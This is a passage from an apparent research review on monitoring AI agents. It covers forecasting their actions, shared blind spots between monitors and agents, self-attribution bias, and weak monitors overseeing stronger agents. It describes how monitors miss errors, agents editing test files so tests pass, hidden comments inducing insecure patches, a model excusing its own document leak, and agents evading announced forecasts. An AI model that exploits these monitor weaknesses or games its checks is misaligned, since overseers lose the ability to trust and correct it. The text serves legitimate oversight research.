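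Much of the fidelity comes from both models knowing the right answer. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", median fidelity fell from 0.718 to 0.498, and for "false" it fell to 0.407. A monitor that knows the correct answers can forecast a capable agent quite well just by assuming the agent will be right, but an overseer usually cares more about when the agent will be wrong.

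They also tested something close to counterfactual prediction by deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time and comparing how far each model's log-odds moved. The median fidelity of these changes was 0.451, well below the 0.718 for answers. But comparing a model with itself before and after an edit removes the easy part, knowing the right answer, so this gap doesn't show that the effects of edits are intrinsically harder to forecast. Among questions with the same correct answer, the two kinds of fidelity were similar. When the answer was "true", fidelity was 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for changes, and when it was "false", 0.407 and 0.429.

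Accuracy varied widely between prompts. When one sentence in the passage strongly supported the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a rule based on overlapping words. On the other prompts, it succeeded only 47% of the time. Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements on the Claude or GPT-5 models because their developers do not release the necessary probabilities.

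### A decision, from what the agent believes

A forecaster can also start from the agent's own view of a situation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average. For every case, each model answered three prompts that asked how likely something was and thirteen that asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

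The forecaster here is a simple statistical model. It assigns each case one number z between 0 and 1, which represents the agent's degree of belief, and calculates the probability of a "yes" decision from

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β log(z / (1 − z)).

The two constants describe how the agent turns belief into action. For example, an agent with β = 3 that is equally likely to say yes or no at z = 1/3 would say yes 11% of the time at z = 0.2 and 89% at z = 0.5.

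Smolin and Wilder estimated z from the agent's answers about likelihood and used it to forecast the agent's decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to forecast the answers. For the most capable models, the forecasts had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. A single stated probability provided over 90% of the available predictive power in the best models, but less in weak ones. Weak models were also more sensitive to framing, and often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt presented the same choice as a bet.

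These results look much better than those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found that models' descriptions of their own tendencies had almost no relation to their behaviour. One likely reason is that Smolin and Wilder asked the models about the patient or the game rather than about themselves, and used a statistical model to predict what they would do. Asking an agent whether it believes a test is faulty may therefore reveal more about its next step than asking whether it would cheat. However, the evidence covers only single decisions about one yes-or-no fact, and the models had no reason to misreport their beliefs, whereas a deceptive agent might have one.

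The agent's reasoning also limits how early a forecast can be accurate. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had produced. A forecaster that hasn't seen the reasoning can't know what the agent will produce. Forecasts generally improved when they used answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision.

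### A mistake

Models in one family may resemble each other more in how they fail than in what they answer. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a detector with only about 5 million parameters that estimates whether a model's answer is correct. It reads the model's final-layer activations and its attention maps, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of the text as it processes the rest. A program labels the training data by comparing the model's answers with known solutions, so no human labels are needed.

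One detector was trained on Qwen3-1.7B and then used, without further training, on a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table compares its AUROC with those of a detector trained directly on the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads only the text.

| Questions | Gnosis trained on the 4B model | Gnosis trained on the 1.7B model | 8B reward model |
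|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trivia | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Academic subjects | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The signs of a coming error therefore seem similar in both models. The transfer works best between models with a similar writing style, and Ghasemabadi and Niu do not expect Gnosis to work on unrelated models. They also excluded runs that ended without a valid answer, which made up 11% of the larger model's attempts at the mathematics problems.

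Gnosis is nearly as accurate when 40% of an answer has been generated as when the answer is complete. The early prediction is a forecast because the final answer does not exist yet, but the model may already have made the mistake that will make the answer wrong.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, compared the kinds of mistakes models make in mathematics. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each wrong answer with types of failure, and ranked the types by frequency. The combined ranking for three small Qwen models had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for Qwen2.5-72B, where 1 would mean an identical order. The equivalent correlation for Llama models was 0.88, but the correlations across families were only 0.46 and 0.43.

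This profile is useful. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B critiques of the small models' most typical mistakes, it solved 84.0% of one set of problems, up from 80.5% with ordinary worked examples. But the rankings only compare how often each type of failure occurs. A monitor can use them to decide to watch for misread conditions or arithmetic slips, but not to predict which answers will contain them. If it has the same weaknesses as the agent, it may also overlook those errors.

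### When a warning can be certain

A monitor that must warn of harm before it happens needs a forecast. An ordinary runtime-verification monitor can't report a violation until every conceivable continuation would break a rule. Predictive runtime verification gives the monitor a model of the system, so it can ignore continuations the system cannot produce and may reach a verdict earlier.

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, applied it to a rover that measures radiation in a simulated store of nuclear waste. If a reading is orange or red, the rover has to return to the entrance and abort the mission. After each event, the monitor gives one of four verdicts on a property such as "the rover completes its mission":

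- True, if the property holds in every continuation that the model allows.
- False, if it fails in every continuation that the model allows.
- Unknown, if it holds in some and fails in others.
- Rejected, if the rover has already done something that the model does not allow.

After a red radiation reading, the model allows no way to complete the mission, so the monitor predicted failure two events before the rover aborted. The largest gain Ferrando and colleagues report for the rover is eight events, when the monitor confirmed that the rover would cover every waypoint. But by then the rover had already made all the required moves, so an ordinary monitor could have confirmed this just as early. If the rover ignored the radiation and drove on, the model gave no advance warning, and the monitor could reject the illegal move only after it happened.

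A model can also let a monitor draw firm conclusions about events it never observes, as in Bollig's example of the hidden error. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, consider a rule that signal *a* must occur within 10 units of time and signal *b* must not occur within 20. Suppose the system never emits *b* in the first unit of time or within 10 units after an *a*. If the monitor observes *a* at time 0, again between 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16, the 10-unit periods after each *a* overlap and rule out *b* until at least time 25. The monitor can therefore confirm at time 16 that the system has obeyed the rule, even if it cannot detect *b*.

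This certainty requires an exact list of what the system can do, and the time needed to prepare a monitor from that list rises quickly as the system grows. In a stress test by Ferrando and colleagues, preparation took about a tenth of a second for a model with 10 states and more than six minutes for one with 200. AI agents present a more basic difficulty because their policies give some probability to a vast range of actions, so hardly any outcome is inevitable and the verdict would nearly always be "unknown". A monitor for such an agent has to estimate the probability of harm, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be to justify a warning.

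### Steps that look harmless

*PreAct-Bench* tests this kind of forecast on 1,000 short runs from five domains, including academia, cybersecurity and politics. In one run about university admissions, the agent publishes the criteria, adjusts the scoring weights and discusses how well applicants fit with particular staff. Each step would be normal on its own, but together they make it easier to favour candidates chosen in advance. GPT-5-mini wrote an ethical and an unethical run for each task, and the researchers then replaced telltale phrases such as "frame as" with neutral wording.

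The forecaster sees only the harmless-looking steps. Its F1 score combines the share of bad runs it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Flagging every run would score 0.667, because half the runs are bad. The table gives average F1 scores over the five domains.

| Forecaster | Seeing the first 40% of the harmless-looking steps | Seeing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| People | Not tested | 0.907 |
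| GPT-5-mini | 0.816 | 0.852 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.258 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.266 | 0.796 |
| Linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.044 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 0.182 | 0.588 |

When shown all the preparatory steps, the better models scored fairly close to people, although the human average excludes some annotators who did very badly. Guardrail models, which developers train to recognise explicit harm, scored between 0.175 and 0.261. When shown only the first 40% of the steps, most models did far worse than a rule that flags everything, which suggests that they rarely flagged anything.

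The two exceptions are hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini wrote the runs, so it may have recognised its own plots. GPT-4o scored higher when given fewer steps, which is odd if the score measures foresight. Hindsight was much easier, with GPT-4o scoring at least 0.95 in every domain when the openly unethical steps were included.

The benchmark also has no real agent whose policy a monitor could learn, because a language model wrote each unethical run around a hidden objective it was given. The test therefore measures how well a forecaster recognises suspicious preparations in general. The probe is also limited because, unlike Gnosis, it has no access to the internal state of the system that produced the run. It reads only Llama's activations as Llama processes the run.

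### Lead time against false alarms

Reasoning made the Qwen3 models worse on average at every size tested, and the loss was largest for the biggest model, Qwen3-30B. In the reasoning behind missed cases, the models mostly trusted official-looking procedures or judged each step separately, and so missed the pattern. Reasoning did bring the models' estimates of how likely a run was to end badly closer to people's.

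Whether reasoning makes a worse monitor also depends on how common bad runs are. *PreAct-Bench* reports how often each model misses a bad run, and how many of its flags would be correct if 8% of runs were bad. For 1,000 runs, 80 of them bad, these rates imply:

| Forecaster | Bad runs caught, out of 80 | False alarms, out of 920 good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 69 | 128 |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 59 | 7 |
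| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 55 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 44 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 38 | 5 |

Reasoning clearly hurt Qwen3-30B, which caught 21 fewer bad runs and raised only 2 fewer false alarms. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B caught 11 fewer bad runs but raised 59 fewer false alarms, a trade that many developers would accept. Gemma 3 27B had the best F1 score in this table, but almost two out of three of its flags would be wrong. None of these models met the benchmark's standard for a useful monitor, which is to miss at most 25% of bad runs and be right in at least 70% of its flags.

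The 8% figure comes from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and agents may misbehave much less often. If one run in 1,000 were bad, only about one in twelve flags from Qwen3-30B without reasoning would be correct.

A developer can decide how many false alarms to tolerate by weighing the disruption of pausing an agent against the harm a pause would prevent. If the harm is 50 times as bad as the disruption, a pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 2%. Early in a run, however, there is little evidence to distinguish good runs from bad ones, so a threshold that catches most of the bad runs will also stop many good ones. Waiting for another step usually improves the forecast, and has no downside as long as the monitor can still prevent the harm.

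Nearly every model easily identifies the openly unethical step in *PreAct-Bench*, so a monitor that inspects each action before it runs could usually block that step without forecasting it. Early warnings justify their false alarms when this check would miss the last step or come too late. The preparatory steps may do damage themselves, for example if an agent has already changed the scoring scheme for real applicants. The last step may happen somewhere the monitor can't see, or a person may need an hour to respond to an agent that acts in seconds.

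## How similarity between monitor and agent hides errors

The misleading sentence described earlier led GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to the same wrong answer on an arithmetic problem, so Gemini could have predicted GPT-5.5's mistake by doing the problem itself. For the same reason, a monitor built on Gemini that read the sentence would probably have marked the wrong answer as correct. The more a monitor resembles an agent, the better it can use its own behaviour to predict the agent's, but the more of the agent's mistakes it is likely to share.

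An agent's similarity to its monitor can hide errors in three ways. Suppose the agent's is_prime function wrongly returns true for 1. A monitor with a shared blind spot also treats 1 as prime, so it approves the function no matter who wrote it. A monitor with a preference for its own text approves the function more readily than an equally wrong one written by another model. A monitor with self-attribution bias approves the function when it appears in the monitor's own earlier message, but rejects the same code when a user pastes it into a new conversation.

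### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, which doesn't reveal whether they would miss the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that removes the agreement accuracy alone would produce. It starts from the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question if each picks an option o according to its own probabilities:

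c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

It then works out how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, this is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. CAPA is the extra agreement as a share of the most there could be:

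CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, take two questions with four options each, where A is always correct. The agent answers A to question 1 and B to question 2. All four monitors below are also right half the time, so c_exp is 0.25 + 0.25/3, or 1/3.

| Monitor's answer to question 1 | Monitor's answer to question 2 | c_obs | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 1 |
| A | B or C, with equal probability | 0.75 | 0.625 |
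| A | C | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | A | 0 | −0.5 |

Error consistency, an older measure, depends only on whether each model was right. It would give a perfect score of 1 to the monitor that answers C to question 2, even though that monitor disagrees with the agent's wrong answer and could expose it.

CAPA assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 80% of wrong answers go to one option and 10% to each of the other two, two unrelated models that are both wrong pick the same option 66% of the time instead of 33%. Unrelated models with 50% accuracy would then have a CAPA of about 0.12 instead of 0. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to estimate how often wrong answers match. The correction matters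 less for oversight than for tracing where similarity comes from, because a tempting wrong answer can fool the monitor and the agent together even if they have nothing else in common.

### Judges give similar models higher scores

To test whether similarity affects judgement, Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard exam questions, both as multiple choice and in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity (CAPA) to each of nine judges. The judges marked each free-text answer as correct or incorrect without seeing the right answer.

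Judges tended to accept a larger share of answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and acceptance rate. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice form, 51% to 41%.

Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, since good models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the questions, while the judges graded free-text answers. A correlation also can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and nobody has a good way to make a model less similar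 to a judge without changing its capability too.

A monitor similar to its agent may miss the agent's errors because it makes the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. The judge therefore credited a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

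In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often 18 models failed the same questions than the questions' difficulty would explain. They gave more weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more surprising. These shared failures correlated at about 0.5 with judges' tendency to endorse too many answers on a separate set of exam questions, and at about 0.45 on mathematics problems. When they gave less weight to verifiers that shared failures with the model under test or with each other, accuracy rose by 3.5 points over a majority vote. But their weights also favoured more competent verifiers, which may explain part of the gain.

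All of these experiments concern honest mistakes on questions with a known answer. An agent that knowingly edits a test file to make the test pass has not made a mistake that the monitor could share. A high CAPA on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would miss deliberate cheating.

### Do stronger models share more mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 open models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. They also found that strong models gained more from training with a weaker supervisor whose mistakes differed from their own.

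Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate pairs agreed more, even after controlling for shared companies, shared architectures and similar sizes. The confirmation is only partly independent because the larger set came from the leaderboard that Goel and colleagues used.

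Results from 2026 are less clear. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured errors in a pool of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. These correlations are high, but measurements from a single point in time cannot show whether they are rising.

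*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, seems to contradict the trend towards more similar mistakes. It found that failures overlapped most among the weaker open models, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, was the least similar to the rest. But it measured overlap by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed, and chance alone makes this ratio higher for weak models. Two unrelated models that each fail half the questions would overlap by 33%, while two that each fail a tenth would overlap by only 5%. The trend is therefore well supported for models of 2025 and earlier, and unsettled for the newest ones.

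### What a shared miss costs

Developers sometimes add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on the two monitors' miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this standard identity:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

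If each monitor misses 20% of bad actions, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.16ρ:

| Correlation between misses | Bad actions that both miss | Share of one monitor's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a developer who assumed independence would expect 40 of every 1,000 bad actions to get past both monitors, but 120 would. The same formula applies to an agent's honest mistakes if p₁ is the agent's error rate and p₂ is how often the monitor would make an error on the same task.

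As models get stronger, their mistakes can become more similar while joint mistakes become rarer, because each model makes fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two monitors improve from each missing 20% of errors to each missing 10%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of errors that both miss falls from 8.8% to 5.5%. But the second monitor adds less than before, because each now catches 45% of the other's misses, down from 56%.

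Gorbett and colleagues tested how much a developer gains by pairing models from different families. They used linear probes on the activations of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Pairs from different families still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of probe, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

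Calculating a joint miss rate normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if the overseer doesn't know which claim is false. The check can't detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers, depending on the dataset.

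### Larger panels

Adding more monitors runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, that is 2.18. However many judges a developer adds at this correlation, the number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would be expected to produce fewer than one such case. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed.

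A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was correct on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

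Average correlations can also understate how often every model in a panel fails the same problem. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that they would all fail only 2.3%. The difference suggests that all the models fail some problems for a common reason, which pairwise comparisons don't capture.

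Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models compose text by compressing their responses together. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. Five-model panels with the most varied responses gave a wrong majority answer to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other equally capable panels.

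### Checking a relative's work

A monitor usually judges what an agent has produced, whereas the models in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues judged claims that neither of them had written. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the more realistic case in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They ran 37 open models on nine benchmarks and compared how well models checked their own answers, answers from models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. They measured the gain from verification, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the agent's overall accuracy. If an agent is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

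Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of other models in their family, and most from checking those of models from other families. This is because models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Shared blind spots may not explain all of this. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work while solving a problem may find few additional errors when it checks again.

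*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested model judges with cues meant to sway them, such as a hint that most people preferred one answer. When a second model from the same family audited the judge, it recovered only a fraction of the accuracy lost to the cue. The best auditor from outside the family varied with the cue.

These results are compatible with the small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues found. An agent's wrong answers are errors that the agent itself accepts as correct, so a closely related model is more likely to accept them than to accept false claims from a neutral source. The case for using a different model family is therefore stronger when choosing a monitor for an agent than when adding a second monitor to a first.

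### Preference for one's own text

Several earlier studies reported that language models prefer their own answers when judging. They typically showed a judge its own answer next to a better one from another model, and counted a vote for its own answer as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that the judge had already answered these questions wrongly. It may choose the worse answer because the question is hard for it, regardless of who wrote the answers.

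Their baseline replaces the judge's bad answer with a bad answer from a third model and repeats the vote against the same better answer. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

self-preference = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

They applied this to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the self-preference originally measured exceeded the baseline. On one set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, just 0.3 points more often than it voted for another model's. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own 62.0% of the time, a difference of 19.3 points. The effect therefore remains in some models, more often in larger ones, but the Qwen2.5-72B figure is based on only 50 questions because the model got so few wrong.

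Some of the remaining self-preference may reflect style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of comparisons, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's code in about 64% of the same comparisons. But Claude also picked the documented solution 84% of the time when only one had documentation. After the researchers gave all the code the same style and documentation, they found no significant self-preference.

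This preference matters most when a model chooses between several answers. A monitor that judges one action at a time makes no such comparison, although a familiar style could still make it more lenient.

### Leniency towards one's own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of presentation by having models rate the same action in different places in a conversation. In the neutral version, a user presents the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appears in the model's own previous message, or the model produces and rates it in a single message. Developers use formats like these when they ask a coding agent to review code it just wrote.

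In one test, models rated patches for real software problems, and the researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked. When a model had just written the patch, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.89 if it gave them in the same message and 0.92 in the next one. On a fixed set of patches that the model had not written, the AUROC was 0.99 in both formats. An AUROC of 0.89 means that the model rates a failing patch above a working one about 11 times in 100, compared with about once in 100 at 0.99.

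Some of that difference may come from using different monitors. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. A comparison using only the model's own live patches avoids this problem. The AUROC was 0.99 when those patches appeared in a new conversation, so the format caused the drop.

Just telling a model that it wrote the code typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias appeared when the conversation implied that the model was the author, and was strongest when it really had written the code. In another test, comments hidden in the code had induced the model to write insecure patches, and a monitor was five times as likely to approve one when the conversation implied that the monitor had written it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential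 documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Allowing a model to reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

A developer could easily miss this fault. Tests of monitors often use stored examples from other models or from people, on which the biased formats may work almost perfectly. These formats also require less computation, because the model can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the bias in long agent runs is unknown.

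The follow-up questions OpenAI asked its agents carry some of the same risk, because the agent stays in the original conversation and answers about its own behaviour, although a separate monitor makes the final judgement. But a new conversation doesn't remove blind spots that the monitor and agent share. If the is_prime function is wrong because the model treats 1 as prime, a copy of the model is likely to approve it in any format.

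## Weak monitors judging stronger agents

A developer who wants a monitor that differs from the agent often ends up with a weaker one. A common plan is to use a trusted older or smaller model to watch a stronger one that is not yet trusted. This plan could not work if the monitor had to foresee everything the agent does. Two well-known arguments that a weaker monitor can't do this prove less than they seem to.

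### Predicting the result without the moves

IBM's Deep Blue was the first chess program to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted each move. They still knew it would try to win, and a beginner playing it could be almost certain of losing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, used the term Vingean uncertainty for cases where an observer is unsure what a more capable agent will do but much more confident about the outcome. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected a story about a superhumanly intelligent character because nobody could write it.

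Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online guide to alignment, compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer overlooked.

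Flagging every action that a weak monitor rates as improbable is therefore a poor way to catch misconduct, because the monitor would also flag the agent's cleverest honest work.

Confidence about results also depends on knowing what the agent wants. We know that a chess program plays to win. If a weak monitor knew that the is_prime agent cared only about passing tests, it could predict that the agent will get the faulty test to pass. If it knew that the agent cared about correct code, it could predict that the agent will report the fault. But the agent's goal is what the overseer is trying to find out. Arbital suggests inferring the goal from the results of the agent's past actions, and the prediction then depends on earlier checks of what the agent did.

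Some of a stronger agent's behaviour is still easy to predict. In noughts and crosses, the best moves are common knowledge, so greater intelligence makes no difference. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a beginner who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Restricting an AI agent's tools also makes some of its behaviour easy to predict. An agent with no way to send email can't email a customer list to anyone, however clever it is, as long as the restriction holds.

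A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. That person could also play as well as Deep Blue, though very slowly, so the objection doesn't refute the argument that predicting a player's exact moves requires playing at least as well. But it matters for oversight, because an overseer who can run the agent is in the same position. A weak monitor can estimate what a much stronger agent will do by resampling it, without any skill at the task. The Vingean argument therefore limits only monitors that have to forecast using their own abilities.

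### An agent that learns the forecast

The other argument applies even to a very capable monitor. Suppose the monitor announces whether the is_prime agent will edit the test file, and the agent always does the opposite of the announcement. Then any announcement the monitor makes will be false. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued that human choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined an "avoider" who repeats the predictor's calculation to learn the prediction, then does something else. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, reply that his argument depends on a hidden assumption, which they call the compatibility premise. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, while the avoider has to calculate what the predictor will predict, and Scriven assumes that both can have enough time and memory to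 finish. Without that assumption, a failure to predict the avoider may only mean that the predictor needed to do more calculation.

A predictor can also keep its forecast secret. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) describes Alice sealing her prediction of Bob's choice in an envelope that he opens after choosing. She needs only slightly more computing power than Bob. For example, one program running for n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that runs for n² steps. No program can do this in far fewer than n² steps, so a monitor with much less computing power than its agents has no method that can predict all of them. It may still be able to predict a particular agent, such as a chess program with only one legal move.

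Probabilistic forecasts can remain correct even when the agent hears them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an "oracle" that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even when the program can consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle's rules permit either answer when the true probability is exactly one half.

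A monitor that announces probabilities can sometimes forecast correctly even when the agent reacts to the forecast. Suppose an agent that hears forecast p edits the test file with probability 0.6 − 0.5p. If the monitor announces 0.4, the agent edits the file 40% of the time, and the forecast is correct. At least one forecast will be correct if the agent's probability of editing the file changes smoothly with the forecast. But if the agent always edits the file when the forecast is below 0.5 and never edits it when the forecast is 0.5 or higher, no forecast can be correct.

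The diagonal argument therefore rules out a monitor that gives the agent accurate forecasts no matter how the agent responds to them. It doesn't rule out forecasts kept from the agent, and it doesn't apply to checks on a completed edit, because the agent can't change what it has already done.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a theoretical limit that also applies to checking, when the overseer has to approve a program before it runs. If a program does something harmful only after another calculation finishes, the overseer has to know whether that calculation ever finishes, and no general method can determine this for every program. Exact evaluation is possible for restricted designs with inputs of fixed length. A language model that accepts a limited amount of text also has a finite number of possible inputs, but there are too many to test them all. With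 a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

### Knowing what the agent knew

An overseer could predict an agent's action perfectly and still miss what is wrong with it. To judge the action, the overseer has to know whatever the agent knew that makes the action bad, but doesn't have to foresee it. Christiano calls this difficulty the informed oversight problem.

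Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem in terms of rewards. An agent produces an output y, whose true value to the overseer is U(y). The overseer can't observe U(y) directly, so it gives the agent a score, B(y). Oversight works if the agent knows nothing that would let it predict an error in that score. If it can predict one, it may earn a high score for work it knows is bad.

The overseer may lack this knowledge even if it is more capable than the agent. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, but hands in only some of the numbers. The overseer wants to reward the agent if those numbers are part of a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle itself, but most of the solutions it finds will not contain the agent's numbers, and finding them doesn't show whether another solution does. The overseer could check immediately if the agent showed the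 rest of its solution.

A copied artwork is harder to deal with. An agent asked for an original picture might submit a close copy of an obscure painting. Even a monitor that had predicted the picture in every detail would approve it if the monitor had never seen the painting. If the agent looked the painting up during the run, the log records where the picture came from, and a weak monitor can compare the two. But if the model memorised the painting during training, the log contains nothing relevant. Resampling doesn't help much either, because the monitor needs to know what the agent would have produced if it had never seen the painting, and finding that out directly would mean retraining the model without it.

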